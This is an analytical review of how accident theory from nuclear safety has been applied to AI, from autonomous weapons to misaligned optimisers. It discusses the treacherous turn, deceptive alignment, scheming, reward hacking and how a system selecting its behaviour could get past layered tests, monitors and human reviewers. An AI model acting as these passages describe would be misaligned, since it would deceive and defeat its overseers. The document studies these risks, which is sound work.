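Leveson and colleagues praised Sagan's collection of near-misses but thought it left open whether the system was safe or lucky. The absence of an accidental war counts against the view that one was very likely, but it is weak evidence that the danger was small. Nobody knows the real chance that any given mishap would have led to disaster, but the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that if each of 20 mishaps had carried a 1 in 100 chance, the world would still have had an 82 percent chance of surviving them all.

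Sagan also searched for dangerous events, so his cases cannot show how often such events happened. That would require counting the alarms that people handled without trouble and the days when nothing went wrong as well. The Berkeley researchers had the opposite bias, since they chose organisations with good records. Sagan's method can still test the optimists' claims, because a few clear cases are enough to show that backups can create hazards and that commanders will trade safety for readiness.

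The events of November 1979 best support the objection that the safeguards held, because officers compared independent sensors as the designers had intended. At Volk Field, a telephone call and a car stopped the aircraft. This shows some resilience, but nobody had designed it as a safeguard. Over Siberia, the outcome depended on the restraint of pilots on both sides. At Malmstrom, the crews had removed the safeguard themselves.

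McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser during the crisis, later wrote that the risk of nuclear war had been small because the two leaders were prudent and had "unchallenged final control". Waltz similarly argued that the fear of nuclear retaliation makes leaders cautious. Sagan could accept that the leaders were cautious, but the events at Malmstrom, Bomber Command and Volk Field show that they had less control over their forces than Bundy believed.

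Sagan concluded that organisations face "severe limits" on how safely they can manage nuclear weapons. The evidence supports this, and it shows that serious hazards remained even in a force with plenty of discipline, money and backups. It does not show that an accidental war was likely in any given year, or that one must eventually happen no matter what people change.

Sagan compared the superpowers' survival of the Cold War to "walking across thin ice", and thought it would be foolish to rely on doing it again. He wanted the United States and Russia to keep very small arsenals, with parts of the weapons stored away from their missiles and aircraft. In *On the Brink*, a later review of the journalist Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, he wrote that no sensible goal required keeping more than a thousand weapons ready for immediate launch. This advice does not depend on knowing how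 likely an accidental war is. Storing warheads separately would loosen the coupling that Perrow thought dangerous, and would give people hours or days to discover the kind of mistake they had only minutes to discover in 1962.

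## How writers on AI took up these theories, 2014 to 2020

Most of the writers who applied Perrow's and Sagan's ideas to AI between 2014 and 2020 began with weapons. Governments at United Nations talks in Geneva were discussing autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. They talked mainly about law and who would be responsible for an unlawful attack. On 16 October 2014, John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) gave a talk in New York on the safety of such weapons, with the subtitle "Catastrophic accidents in complex systems". Two 2016 reports, one by Paul Scharre and one by UNIDIR, cite both this talk and Perrow's book.

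### Scharre on weapons that keep failing

Scharre was a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) set aside law and ethics and asked how much harm an autonomous weapon could do by mistake. He argued that this depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is and how long the weapon can keep failing before a person corrects it. To show why the time matters, he compared four weapons for destroying enemy radars. All four could use the same sensor and target-recognition program, so they could make the same mistake but cause different amounts of damage.

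| Weapon | What a person decides | How long it can search | Result if it mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | Which radar to attack | About four and a half minutes | One wrong target at most, and the operator can stop firing |
| Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a radar | Which area to search | More than two and a half hours | One wrong target for each Harpy, and operators may be unable to recall those in the air |
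| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | Whether to attack each radar it finds | Hours, over a wide area | One missile may go astray before the operator halts the attacks |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | Whether to send it out | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | It can keep attacking until it runs out of missiles |

The number of weapons also matters, because identical weapons run the same software and share its faults. Suppose a military has 1,000 of them, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about one fails on a typical day, and commanders can deal with it. If one shared fault causes all the failures, all 1,000 fail together about once every three years. Scharre thought people gave some protection against this, since thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once.

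Scharre took from Perrow the claim that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable, even if rare. His main example was Three Mile Island, where the operators did not understand the plant well enough to correct it. A person supervising a fast weapon might likewise have the authority to stop it but too little time or information to judge when to do so.

Scharre preferred weapons that wait for a person to approve each attack. He compared this person to a stock market circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices fall too fast. The pause stops one bad attack from leading straight to the next, so in Perrow's terms it loosens the coupling. Scharre also used the example of Petrov, who had doubted a warning of only five missiles. He wrote that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do".

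Scharre considered high-reliability organisations as another answer. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict programme for checking submarine design, materials and construction, and has never lost a submarine certified under it. But Scharre doubted that others could copy this, because other parts of the American military did not work this way and Soviet and Russian submarines had far more accidents. He called it effectively impossible to hold every autonomous weapon in every country to the same standard.

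He relied on a 2014 report by Chatham House, a British research institute, for his nuclear near-misses, and referred readers to Sagan for deeper analysis. He concluded that militaries would find autonomous weapons harder to manage safely than nuclear ones, partly because more countries could acquire them and because commanders might take less care with a weapon that seemed precise and less destructive.

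### UNIDIR on the limits of a human check

Later that year, UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) used both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. It reprinted Sagan's comparison of the two and mostly favoured normal accident theory, the more pessimistic one.

Like Scharre, UNIDIR expected autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled, but it gave more attention to machine learning. It argued that even the people who run a trained network do not fully understand what it has learned, so designers could not always inspect a weapon's program and correct it, as many people assumed they could. Testing would also be difficult. Google had driven its experimental cars more than two million kilometres on real roads and still wanted considerably more testing, and UNIDIR found it hard to imagine an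 equivalent trial for a weapon that chose its own targets. Parnas had made much the same objection to missile defence.

UNIDIR also gave examples of how safety might conflict with winning a battle. A commander planning a surprise attack may order radio silence, and then nobody can monitor an autonomous weapon or shut it down. A predictable weapon is safer for the side that uses it, but the enemy can learn to counter it.

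UNIDIR disagreed with Scharre most about human oversight. It treated a person overseeing a machine as another backup, and applied Sagan's argument that backups can cause accidents. Automation replaces some of people's work with the different and sometimes harder job of working out what the machine is doing and intervening in time. UNIDIR concluded that human–machine teams would not be enough to prevent accidents, and that the people in them might become scapegoats for machines they could not control. Scharre had also warned that human approval means little if operators trust the machine without question, but he thought that training and a culture of responsibility could prevent this.

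UNIDIR wanted governments to decide what was acceptable before relying on operators. One option was a ban or moratorium on autonomous weapons, under which anyone who wanted to introduce one would have to show that it was safe. UNIDIR thought this was unlikely to happen.

Some of UNIDIR's claims went further than the research behind them. It wrote without qualification that redundancy "is a cause of accidents", although Bunn had shown that Sagan's result depended on his assumptions. It also wrote that high-reliability organisations prevent errors by reducing differences between people, but the Berkeley group had found that on aircraft carriers newcomers who questioned the routine mattered as well as shared training.

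UNIDIR also connected accident theory with research on machine learning. It quoted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which describes a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it will not find any mess. UNIDIR asked whether a weapon trained to recognise tanks might likewise learn to recognise something else, such as the light on a cloudy day.

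### Maas on "normal AI accidents"

The legal researcher Matthijs Maas, at the University of Copenhagen, applied the argument to AI in general in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (2018). He thought people underestimated the risk because they pictured a factory robot or a malfunctioning chatbot. He was more worried about networks of AI systems whose errors could spread quickly.

Maas first argued that many AI systems are complex and opaque. A learned system may go wrong because of a faulty sensor, biased training data, a virus or an input designed to deceive it, and its operators may be unable to tell which. Maas wrote that nobody could prove how such a system would behave. He cited the UNIDIR paper for this, but UNIDIR had written only that such proofs were not possible at the time. He also credited the paper to Borrie and dated it 2014, although it names no author and came out in 2016.

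Maas also argued that, because AI systems are opaque, it may be unclear what a near-miss would look like for some uses of AI. An organisation can learn from a near-miss only if somebody recognises it, as American officers did in June 1980 when their screens showed missiles but their sensors did not. If people could not recognise near-misses, they would get few warnings, and they could infer little from a good record about how badly the system might eventually fail. This is plausible, but Maas gave no example of a near-miss that people had overlooked for this reason.

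His second claim was that AI systems are often tightly coupled and can act faster than a nuclear reactor, so a supervisor may be unable to stop an error in time. He extended Sagan's argument about redundancy to software that monitors an AI system or shuts it down, including tripwires that react to particular behaviour, an idea he took from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Each safeguard adds parts that can fail unnoticed or react in unexpected ways.

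Maas also pointed out that the people who build and run AI systems have aims besides safety. A team close to a deadline may not report an anomaly that looks minor. A company may keep an incident secret because the details would reveal how its system works. Some systems, such as programs that search for unexpected ways into a computer network, are valuable because they are hard to predict.

Finally, Maas argued that competition makes all of this worse. Rivals deceive and hack each other's systems, and each side wants to react faster than the other. He borrowed Scharre's term "flash war" for a conflict that escalates because competing systems interact in ways nobody expected. Developers facing competition are also tempted to release systems before testing them properly. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, similarly warned that militaries competing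 for technological superiority would sometimes lose control of what they built. He wanted rivals to plan together for such accidents.

Maas did not expect these accidents everywhere. If a court uses a program to help with sentencing, people have time to notice errors before anyone acts on them, so a human check can work fairly well. In healthcare, transport and infrastructure, everyone involved wants the systems to be safe, which should encourage them to share lessons.

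These exceptions are hard to reconcile with his other claims. A judge with plenty of time may still accept a program's advice too readily, and companies that make medical systems also have trade secrets. But the court example shows that coupling depends on how people use a system as well as on its software.

Maas called his remedies largely speculative. He did not want regulators to rely only on a human overseer, who might simply take the blame after an accident. He suggested making systems less opaque or less tightly coupled, and limiting their speed or autonomy outside the conditions they were built for. He also suggested that organisations share incident reports, and that they use a variety of AI designs so that one fault could not affect every system at once. He thought these changes might be easier than redesigning a nuclear plant, because people can configure AI in many more ways. Most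 of the measures make sense even to someone who doubts that accidents are inevitable, because they give people more time or prevent common-cause failures.

### Dietterich on reliable organisations

Dietterich turned to the high-reliability researchers instead. In AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), a later version of his 2018 note, he wrote that Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) had drawn his attention to them with its account of how the US Navy retrained the crews of its Aegis air-defence ships after one of the ships shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Dietterich, Scharre suggested that only a high-reliability organisation could use autonomous weapons safely. Scharre had written in 2016 that militaries as a whole were not high-reliability organisations, although a few military communities had very good safety records. If both claims are right, a typical military would have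 to become much more reliable before it could use such weapons safely.

Dietterich argued that people and AI together must form a high-reliability organisation. In his view, an AI system should look for anomalies and near-misses in its own behaviour, its surroundings and what the people are doing. It should combine several different models, so that an error in one does less harm. It should have a model of its own expertise and pass a problem to the right person when necessary. If it detects overconfidence or complacency in the human team, it should be able to halt operations, as the most junior sailor can on a carrier's flight deck.

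He also argued that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be reliable. His example was face recognition by the South Wales police. In 15 deployments at public events, the system found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of its alarms were false. A system meant to miss nobody has to respond to weak matches, and the missile-warning satellites had the same problem. Dietterich thought a police force could manage this if staff checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the errors. But an officer with face recognition in a body camera, confronting someone who might be armed, would have no time to do so.

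This second argument is more convincing, because it requires only that people judge whether they will have time to check an alarm. The first assumes that an organisation becomes reliable by adopting the habits of reliable ones, which the Berkeley group had not shown. The reliable organisations also depended on people who understood their technology. Dietterich recognised this difficulty and asked for AI systems that their users could understand, but in 2018 this was still a goal for research. Letting a machine halt operations also helps only where stopping is safe, as Leveson and colleagues had observed about the carriers.

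The table shows which earlier works each writer cited.

| Work | Theory | Relevant works cited |
|---|---|---|
| Scharre, 2016 | Perrow's, with doubts about copying high-reliability organisations | Perrow, Sagan, Weick and Sutcliffe, Borrie's talk |
| UNIDIR, 2016 | Both, mostly siding with Perrow and Sagan | Perrow, Sagan, Borrie's talk, Scharre's report, *Concrete Problems* |
| Maas, 2018 | Perrow's and Sagan's | Perrow, Sagan, Scharre's report, the UNIDIR paper, *Superintelligence*, *Concrete Problems* |
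| Dietterich, 2018 | High reliability | Perrow, Weick and colleagues, *Army of None* |

### A research agenda on human extinction

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 areas of AI research for their potential to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. They wrote that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited in their abilities and uses to pose that risk.

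They did think that research on the safety of existing systems could help, but they warned that a method which works on today's systems may fail on more powerful ones and leave people with a false sense of security. Sagan had given a similar warning about backups.

Sagan would have recognised some of the dangers on their list, such as developers racing each other and neglecting safety. Another was that developers might not notice that a powerful system was misaligned, meaning roughly that it pursued aims they did not intend, whereas the machines Perrow and Sagan had studied had no aims of their own.

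### Analogy and evidence

Apart from the Harpy and some defences against incoming missiles and rockets, the weapons that Scharre and UNIDIR worried about did not yet exist, so both had to draw their evidence from other machines, most of which followed rules that programmers had written.

The best evidence about speed came from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. American regulators reported that an automated program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours to sell, and that its sales had interacted with those of very fast trading programs. Some researchers disputed this account, and in 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market. The crash shows that fast programs can make a crisis worse before people react, although its cause is less clear. The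 idea of a "flash war" was based on an analogy with this crash. Scharre noted that nobody can halt a war the way regulators can halt trading.

Good evidence also showed that a human check can fail. In 2003 the crew of an American Patriot air-defence battery approved their system's mistaken identification of a British aircraft and shot it down. Studies of aviation and medicine had found a similar readiness to trust machines. This evidence supports UNIDIR's doubts about human oversight, but it does not show that removing the person would be safer.

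Scharre's example of an unforeseen interaction was a flight of eight F-22 fighters whose computers shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed the fault. The error resembles the 1960 one involving the moon, though Scharre's source for the F-22 incident was a retired general speaking on television.

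Only two of the main examples involved learned systems. In one, researchers showed image classifiers pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines, and the classifiers identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. This was strong evidence that learned systems can make mistakes no person would expect, but it came from a laboratory and nobody was harmed. The other was the South Wales face recognition system, which showed how often a learned system could raise false alarms in ordinary use. Neither example shows several failures combining in the way Perrow described.

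The claim that AI accidents are inevitable therefore rested on analogy, and some of the historical examples were poor. Scharre presented the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an accident that even a careful organisation could not have anticipated, and UNIDIR used Chernobyl and the shuttle losses to show that accidents are inevitable. Perrow did not count Chernobyl or Challenger as system accidents. Maas cited Perrow's 1984 book for the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, both of which happened after it was published. Scharre also repeated the story that a training tape caused the NORAD alarm of 1979, which the declassified record does not establish.

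*Machine Failing* (2024), a later article on military software, criticises the scope of both theories as applied to such systems. It looks for the causes of accidents in how militaries buy their systems and develop the software. The Patriot case somewhat supports this approach. The equipment that should have identified the British aircraft as friendly had performed badly in many exercises, and the officials who reviewed the accident could not understand why nobody had properly fixed it. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar concern in 1980 about how the military bought its missile-warning computers.

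## The case that a misaligned optimiser is not an organisational accident

Several writers on AI have argued that training could produce a misaligned optimiser, a system that competently pursues an aim its developers did not intend. They have argued that this danger is unlike anything in the reactors and warning systems that Perrow and Sagan studied. If good behaviour in tests served its aim, the system would pass the tests, and its clean record would give the developers false confidence.

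The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined researchers who watch an AI system in a closed test environment, or sandbox, find it cooperative and let it out, with fatal results. While AI systems are weak, the smarter ones are safer, so developers come to see intelligence as a sign of safety. Bostrom thought this would reverse beyond some point. A system might cooperate while it was weak and turn against people once it was strong enough to succeed, which he called the "treacherous turn".

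### How training could produce an unintended aim

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explained how machine learning might produce a misaligned optimiser. Developers choose a measure of success, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to raise its score. The algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for whatever scores best, but the system it produces need not be one. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a good shape, but the cap does no searching itself.

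Training might, however, produce a system that does search, comparing possible plans by how well they serve some objective. Training selects systems by their scores, so the system's objective may differ from the one the developers intended. Suppose they train a system to find the door in a maze, and every door happens to be red. A system that aims for red things will score as well as one that aims for doors. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it will go to a red object instead of the door. It would still be good at finding its way, whereas a broken part usually makes a machine worse at its job.

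One trial with a blue door would expose that mistake. Hubinger and colleagues were more worried about "deceptive alignment", in which a system with the wrong objective performs well in training because doing so protects that objective. They argued that this requires a system that has an objective extending beyond the next round of training, has some model of what training selects for, and expects the threat of modification to end.

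Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of a robot that runs five times and is trained only after the first two runs. The developers want it to reach corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on the first run, training replaces its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its objective and reaches B on the other three. The wrong objective therefore leads it to perform well in training. The example assumes that the robot has a correct model of the whole arrangement, so it shows that the reasoning is coherent, not that real systems follow it. Hubinger and colleagues themselves said that whether such behaviour is possible and whether it is likely are separate questions.

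In *Scheming AIs*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2023) tried to judge how likely training is to produce a "schemer", a system that performs well in training as a way to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Power is useful for a very wide range of goals, so many different goals might lead a system to scheme and thus score well. The goals that produce good scores without scheming are much more specific, so training might arrive at a schemer's goal instead.

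Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than a person, understands its own situation, and has been trained by standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. This was a personal judgement, and he also gave reasons to think the danger was smaller. Training might keep changing a system's goals however well it performed, in which case scheming would not protect them. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which might lower a system's scores, and developers might be able to make them drop further.

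### Five assumptions behind accident theory

The theories of organisational accidents rest on assumptions that suited reactors and warning computers fairly well.

| Assumption | Where earlier work relied on it |
|---|---|
| Failures are unintended interactions | Perrow's account of the four failures at Three Mile Island |
| The hazard does not respond to safeguards | Calculations of how often backups fail together |
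| Small failures come before large ones | The high-reliability habit of studying every near-miss |
| Operators and machine do not have opposed aims | The carrier crews' checks on the arresting gear |
| Survivors can learn | The US Navy's procedures, which grew out of past errors |

A normal accident needs several failures, but a misaligned optimiser could do harm with every part working. The steps that led to the harm would occur together because the system had selected them to serve its aim. An investigator who looked for an unlucky combination of faults would miss this.

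Accident researchers often picture safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes move over time, with an accident occurring when the holes line up. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reports an objection by Shrivastava and colleagues that the holes might take far longer to line up than anyone expects to run the system. An accident could then be inevitable in theory and hardly matter in practice. That is a good answer to Perrow if the holes move at random, but it does not help against a system that searches for a way through. Sagan had come closest to dropping the assumption that the holes move at random, since some people in his examples took more risks when they felt protected, but they were not trying to defeat the protection.

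Small failures often give warning of large ones because a fault appears whenever something happens to trigger it, as when the relief valve stuck at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island. A schemer that misbehaved in small ways would risk correction for little gain. Carlsmith thought schemers might avoid misbehaving at all until they were extremely confident that nobody would catch them. The same caution would make them useful and fairly harmless for as long as people kept effective control.

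Sagan showed that people inside an organisation have interests that conflict with safety, but nobody at SAC wanted an accidental war. A misaligned optimiser might achieve its aim more easily if its operators were mistaken. This would matter most where developers use AI to do safety research. Carlsmith compared research that merely looks good to its judges with buggy software that impresses a manager who cannot program. Research that a scheming AI had shaped to help AI systems take power would be more like software written to embezzle from the company.

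Not all accident theorists assumed that survivors could learn from a failure. Rochlin, in his criteria for high-reliability organisations, had already mentioned errors too serious to be allowed even once. Hubinger and colleagues cite a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which the first serious failure might also be too large to recover from, because society depends on so many AI systems and many of them start pursuing their own objectives at the same time. Christiano thought this might first happen during a war or natural disaster. Borning had also feared computer errors during a crisis, but ones that coincided with it by chance.

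A misaligned optimiser differs from an organisational accident mainly in how it responds to safeguards. A system that had a strange aim but did not respond to safeguards would reveal that aim in tests, as the system that aimed for red things would. The case against organisational accident theory therefore depends much more on deceptive alignment than on misalignment in general.

### What three safeguards are worth

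Suppose a developer has three safeguards, such as a test before release, a program that monitors the system in use, and a human reviewer, and each misses 1 percent of dangerous failures. The share of failures that gets past all three depends on how correlated the misses are.

| Relation between the misses | Share that passes all three |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A tenth of each safeguard's misses have one shared cause | About 1 in 1,000 |
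| All the misses have the same cause | 1 in 100 |
| The system selects behaviour that passes all three | The miss rates set no limit |

If three safeguards each miss 1 percent of failures independently, all three miss one failure in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If a tenth of each safeguard's misses share a cause, that cause alone lets 0.1 percent of failures past all three, and the remaining misses add less than one in a million. Even this common-cause failure, which Borning had warned about, can let through at most 1 percent, because the three safeguards cannot all miss a failure more often than any one of them does.

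A system that selects its behaviour can exceed even that ceiling. If exactly one of a million kinds of harmful behaviour would pass all three safeguards, and random faults made every kind equally likely, about one failure in a million would get through. A system that could identify that kind and always chose it would get through every time. Each safeguard would still miss 1 percent of the million kinds, but that figure would no longer predict how often it failed, because the kinds would no longer be equally likely. If no kind passed all three, selection would not help the system get through. The developer therefore needs to know whether any harmful behaviour would pass all three safeguards and whether the system could find it, neither of which can be learned from an average miss rate.

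Computer security specialists face the same problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky explained it in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The dialogue describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. This allows about 10<sup>2400</sup> different inputs, of which perhaps 10<sup>100</sup> make the program misbehave. Someone who fed it a billion random inputs a second would not hit one of these before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understood the program might find one.

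Yudkowsky thought the attacker's intelligence mattered less than the selection of particular outcomes. Any process that strongly favours some outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a laboratory example. Uesato and colleagues trained a learning system against disturbances chosen to make it fail, and found failures that random disturbances would have been extremely unlikely to reveal.

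Yudkowsky also explained why piling up safeguards can add little protection. A programmer might encrypt a file of passwords and hide the key, then encrypt that key and hide another, up to a seventh. But an intruder who has obtained the file and the first keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and will get the seventh key too. Each hiding place also needs more code, which may contain the fault that lets the intruder in. Sagan gave a similar warning about backups. A better design stores only a scrambled form of each password. The computer can check a login against it but cannot turn it back into the password, so there is no key to steal.

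Yudkowsky wanted AI developers to remove dangerous assumptions in the same way. For instance, the system should wait for approval before it uses any new capability, so that safety does not depend on an operator pressing the stop button in time. Leveson and colleagues likewise preferred removing a hazard to adding backups. Yudkowsky accepted extra layers of defence if they did not make the system harder to understand, but he wanted one main defence that could work by itself.

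His follow-up, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that the builder of a simple internet device can look up established practices and use software that others have checked. The builder of a very novel system has to invent the practices. A carrier crew had decades of naval experience to draw on, but developers of a new kind of AI have much less.

The comparison with security has limits. An attacker usually comes from outside, and the defender cannot choose the attacker's aims or observe the attacker's reasoning. AI developers choose how to train a system, can study its internal workings, and decide what it may control. Average miss rates also remain useful for ordinary faults, which a misaligned system would still have.

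### What tests and experiments can show

Training can reward the wrong behaviour. One program learning to race a boat in a video game circled one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the course. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the developers did not intend. The behaviour was in plain view, so it is evidence of a badly chosen measure of success, not of deception.

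Early records of harm also contained little evidence of AI systems working against people. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents in a public database and found some malicious intent in eight. The AI itself could count as the malicious party in only two. In one, a video game's computer-controlled opponents exploited a bug to overpower the players, and in the other, programs for editing Wikipedia kept making competing edits. In both cases, people had given the programs competing goals. The database draws on news reports, so it leaves out incidents that journalists did not hear about, and the systems of 2021 were much less capable than later ones.

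Deception is closer to what the argument predicts. In 2023 Carlsmith knew of no case in which scheming had arisen naturally, though researchers were trying to produce parts of it in the laboratory to study them. By 2025 even sceptics of the danger accepted that leading AI models had shown some deception and that testing for it had become a normal part of safety evaluation.

However, a deceptive answer can have several causes. Carlsmith borrowed an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which someone asks an AI system whether it wants to help people. Human raters would probably prefer a cheerful yes to a long, uncertain answer, even if the latter were truer. Training on their ratings would then teach the system to say yes, even if it had no plan and no information about being in training.

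The system may instead aim only for a high score on the current task. Carlsmith compared this with an engineer who wants good performance reviews for their own sake. Developers can test for it openly by giving the system a task on which bad behaviour really will get a high score. A system that only seeks reward should behave badly, but a schemer might not, because it could lose a larger benefit later. Bad behaviour in such a test is therefore informative, while good behaviour could come from either a well-intentioned system or a schemer.

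Passing a test is evidence against scheming only to the extent that schemers sometimes fail it. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer starts from Carlsmith's 25 percent probability of scheming, and that a harmless system passes the test 99 percent of the time. A pass leaves the probability at about 25 percent if a schemer always passes, and lowers it to about 14 percent if a schemer passes only half the time.

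If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. But this difference would not prove that the system had a hidden aim, because training can also teach it to act differently in situations that resemble tests. To support the full argument, an experiment would have to show that the system behaved well to protect a goal and kept that goal afterwards.

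### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the premise that advanced AI will be hard to control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that people can and should remain in control of it. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. Research might settle the question, as further measurements did for an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject attempts to put a probability on AI risk, because there are no comparable past events or precise models to base it on. That objection applies to Carlsmith's 25 percent, which he offered only as a rough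 personal estimate.

Their main argument is about how organisations adopt technology. If a robot took an order to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more important work. This is a strong reply to stories about machines that follow orders too literally. It is much weaker against deceptive alignment, because a deceptively aligned system would do well in minor jobs and be given more important ones.

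One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows that a system can pass its tests and then fail without any deception. A sepsis detection tool made by the company Epic performed well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why organisations are slow to adopt complex AI for risky work, but hospitals were already using this tool when its failure became clear.

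Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can examine a system's internals, and better AI also helps them detect deception. They can also add defences outside the system, such as limiting its access to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it passes a safety threshold.

These layers protect people only if the system cannot find a way past all of them, so calling them "defence in depth" does not show that they will work. Limits on access are the most convincing part of the reply because they do not depend on anyone discovering the system's aims. Yudkowsky would probably agree, since such limits remove a danger in advance. But they become harder to keep as organisations give AI longer and more varied tasks, which the essay itself predicts organisations will constantly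 be tempted to do.

The two authors expect market forces and regulation to produce much of the caution needed. They point out that Waymo, a self-driving car company known for caution, did better than rivals that took more risks. They also think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for civilian AI accidents. Countries raced to build weapons but not power stations, because a country that runs unsafe power stations suffers most of the harm itself. However, the essay leaves out military AI, so it does not address Scharre's or UNIDIR's worries about weapons.

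Their confidence also depends on a forecast that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. Detecting and containing a deceptive system is manageable if that forecast is right, but otherwise the same defences might not be enough, and good results from weaker systems would be poor evidence about stronger ones.

### What organisations still decide

Even if the whole argument about misaligned optimisers is correct, organisations still decide whether to train such a system, how to check it and when to release it. Hubinger and colleagues thought an objective that outlasts a single task was most likely to arise where training encouraged one. Carlsmith suggested that developers could lower the risk by training on shorter tasks, or by searching harder for bad behaviour before a system understood its own situation. But he also expected developers to have strong reasons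 to train AI for long projects. Sagan had found the same conflict between safety and other goals at Malmstrom, where crews gave up a safeguard to get missiles ready sooner.

Under Carlsmith's standard, safety also depends heavily on the organisation. He counted a system as safe if it would not seek power harmfully with the options it would actually have, even if its aims could cause harm in other situations. Even a schemer could be safe, provided people controlled its abilities, opportunities and incentives. A catastrophe would therefore need a failure of control as well as a misaligned system.

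A schemer might make that failure more likely. Williams and Yampolskiy describe research on "practical drift", in which people slowly depart from written procedures to work more efficiently. A good safety record encourages this because it makes the procedures seem unnecessary. Luck can produce such a record, as the missile-warning officers' history may show, but a schemer would produce one for as long as it waited to act. Bostrom's story is partly about this kind of organisation, whose researchers trust the good test results and, after decades of work, do not want to stop.

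The two explanations therefore mostly cover different parts of the same causal chain. Accident theory can explain why a company chose a risky training method, accepted weak evidence of safety and gave the system more access. It cannot explain why the system behaved well until it had that access and did harm afterwards, which the theory of misaligned optimisers is meant to explain. The claim that such a catastrophe would not be an organisational accident is right about how the system would cause harm, but goes too far if it means that the organisation would be a minor part of the explanation.

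The explanations do differ on how much can be inferred from a good record. After a thousand uneventful trials, an accident theorist can conclude that the failure rate is probably low under similar conditions. Someone worried about a schemer would first ask whether the system could tell the trials from real use. The remedies differ too, because better reporting and training help people deal with faults but may not reveal an aim that the system's behaviour conceals.

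The organisation's share of the blame would depend on what its staff could have known. If they skipped checks or ignored a colleague's warning, Hopkins's kind of explanation, ordinary management failure, would fit well. If they ran every known test and none could have revealed the system's aim, blaming their management would be as unfair as blaming the operators at Three Mile Island, although the organisation would still have chosen to release a system whose aims nobody could check.

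## What "accident" means in machine learning and in accident theory

Writers disagree about whether a misaligned optimiser could cause an "accident" partly because they define the word differently. Machine learning researchers usually call it an accident when a system does harm that its designers did not intend. Perrow's definition depended on how far damage had spread through a system, and Leveson's depends on whether anyone suffered a loss.

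### Harm the designers did not intend

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. In such an accident, a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely specified, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. The paper sorted the causes by where the design process went wrong and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

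| Source of the problem | Research problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Cover a mess with something it can't see through |
| The objective is right but costs too much to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone, because it can't ask about every object |
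| The objective is right but the system learns badly | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but the system learns badly | Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

These problems are hard to fix with a simple rule. Designers could penalise the robot for how much the room differs from its starting state, but the robot would then try to stop people from changing the room too. If they penalised it for being in a position to cause damage, it might break a vase to avoid being able to break it later.

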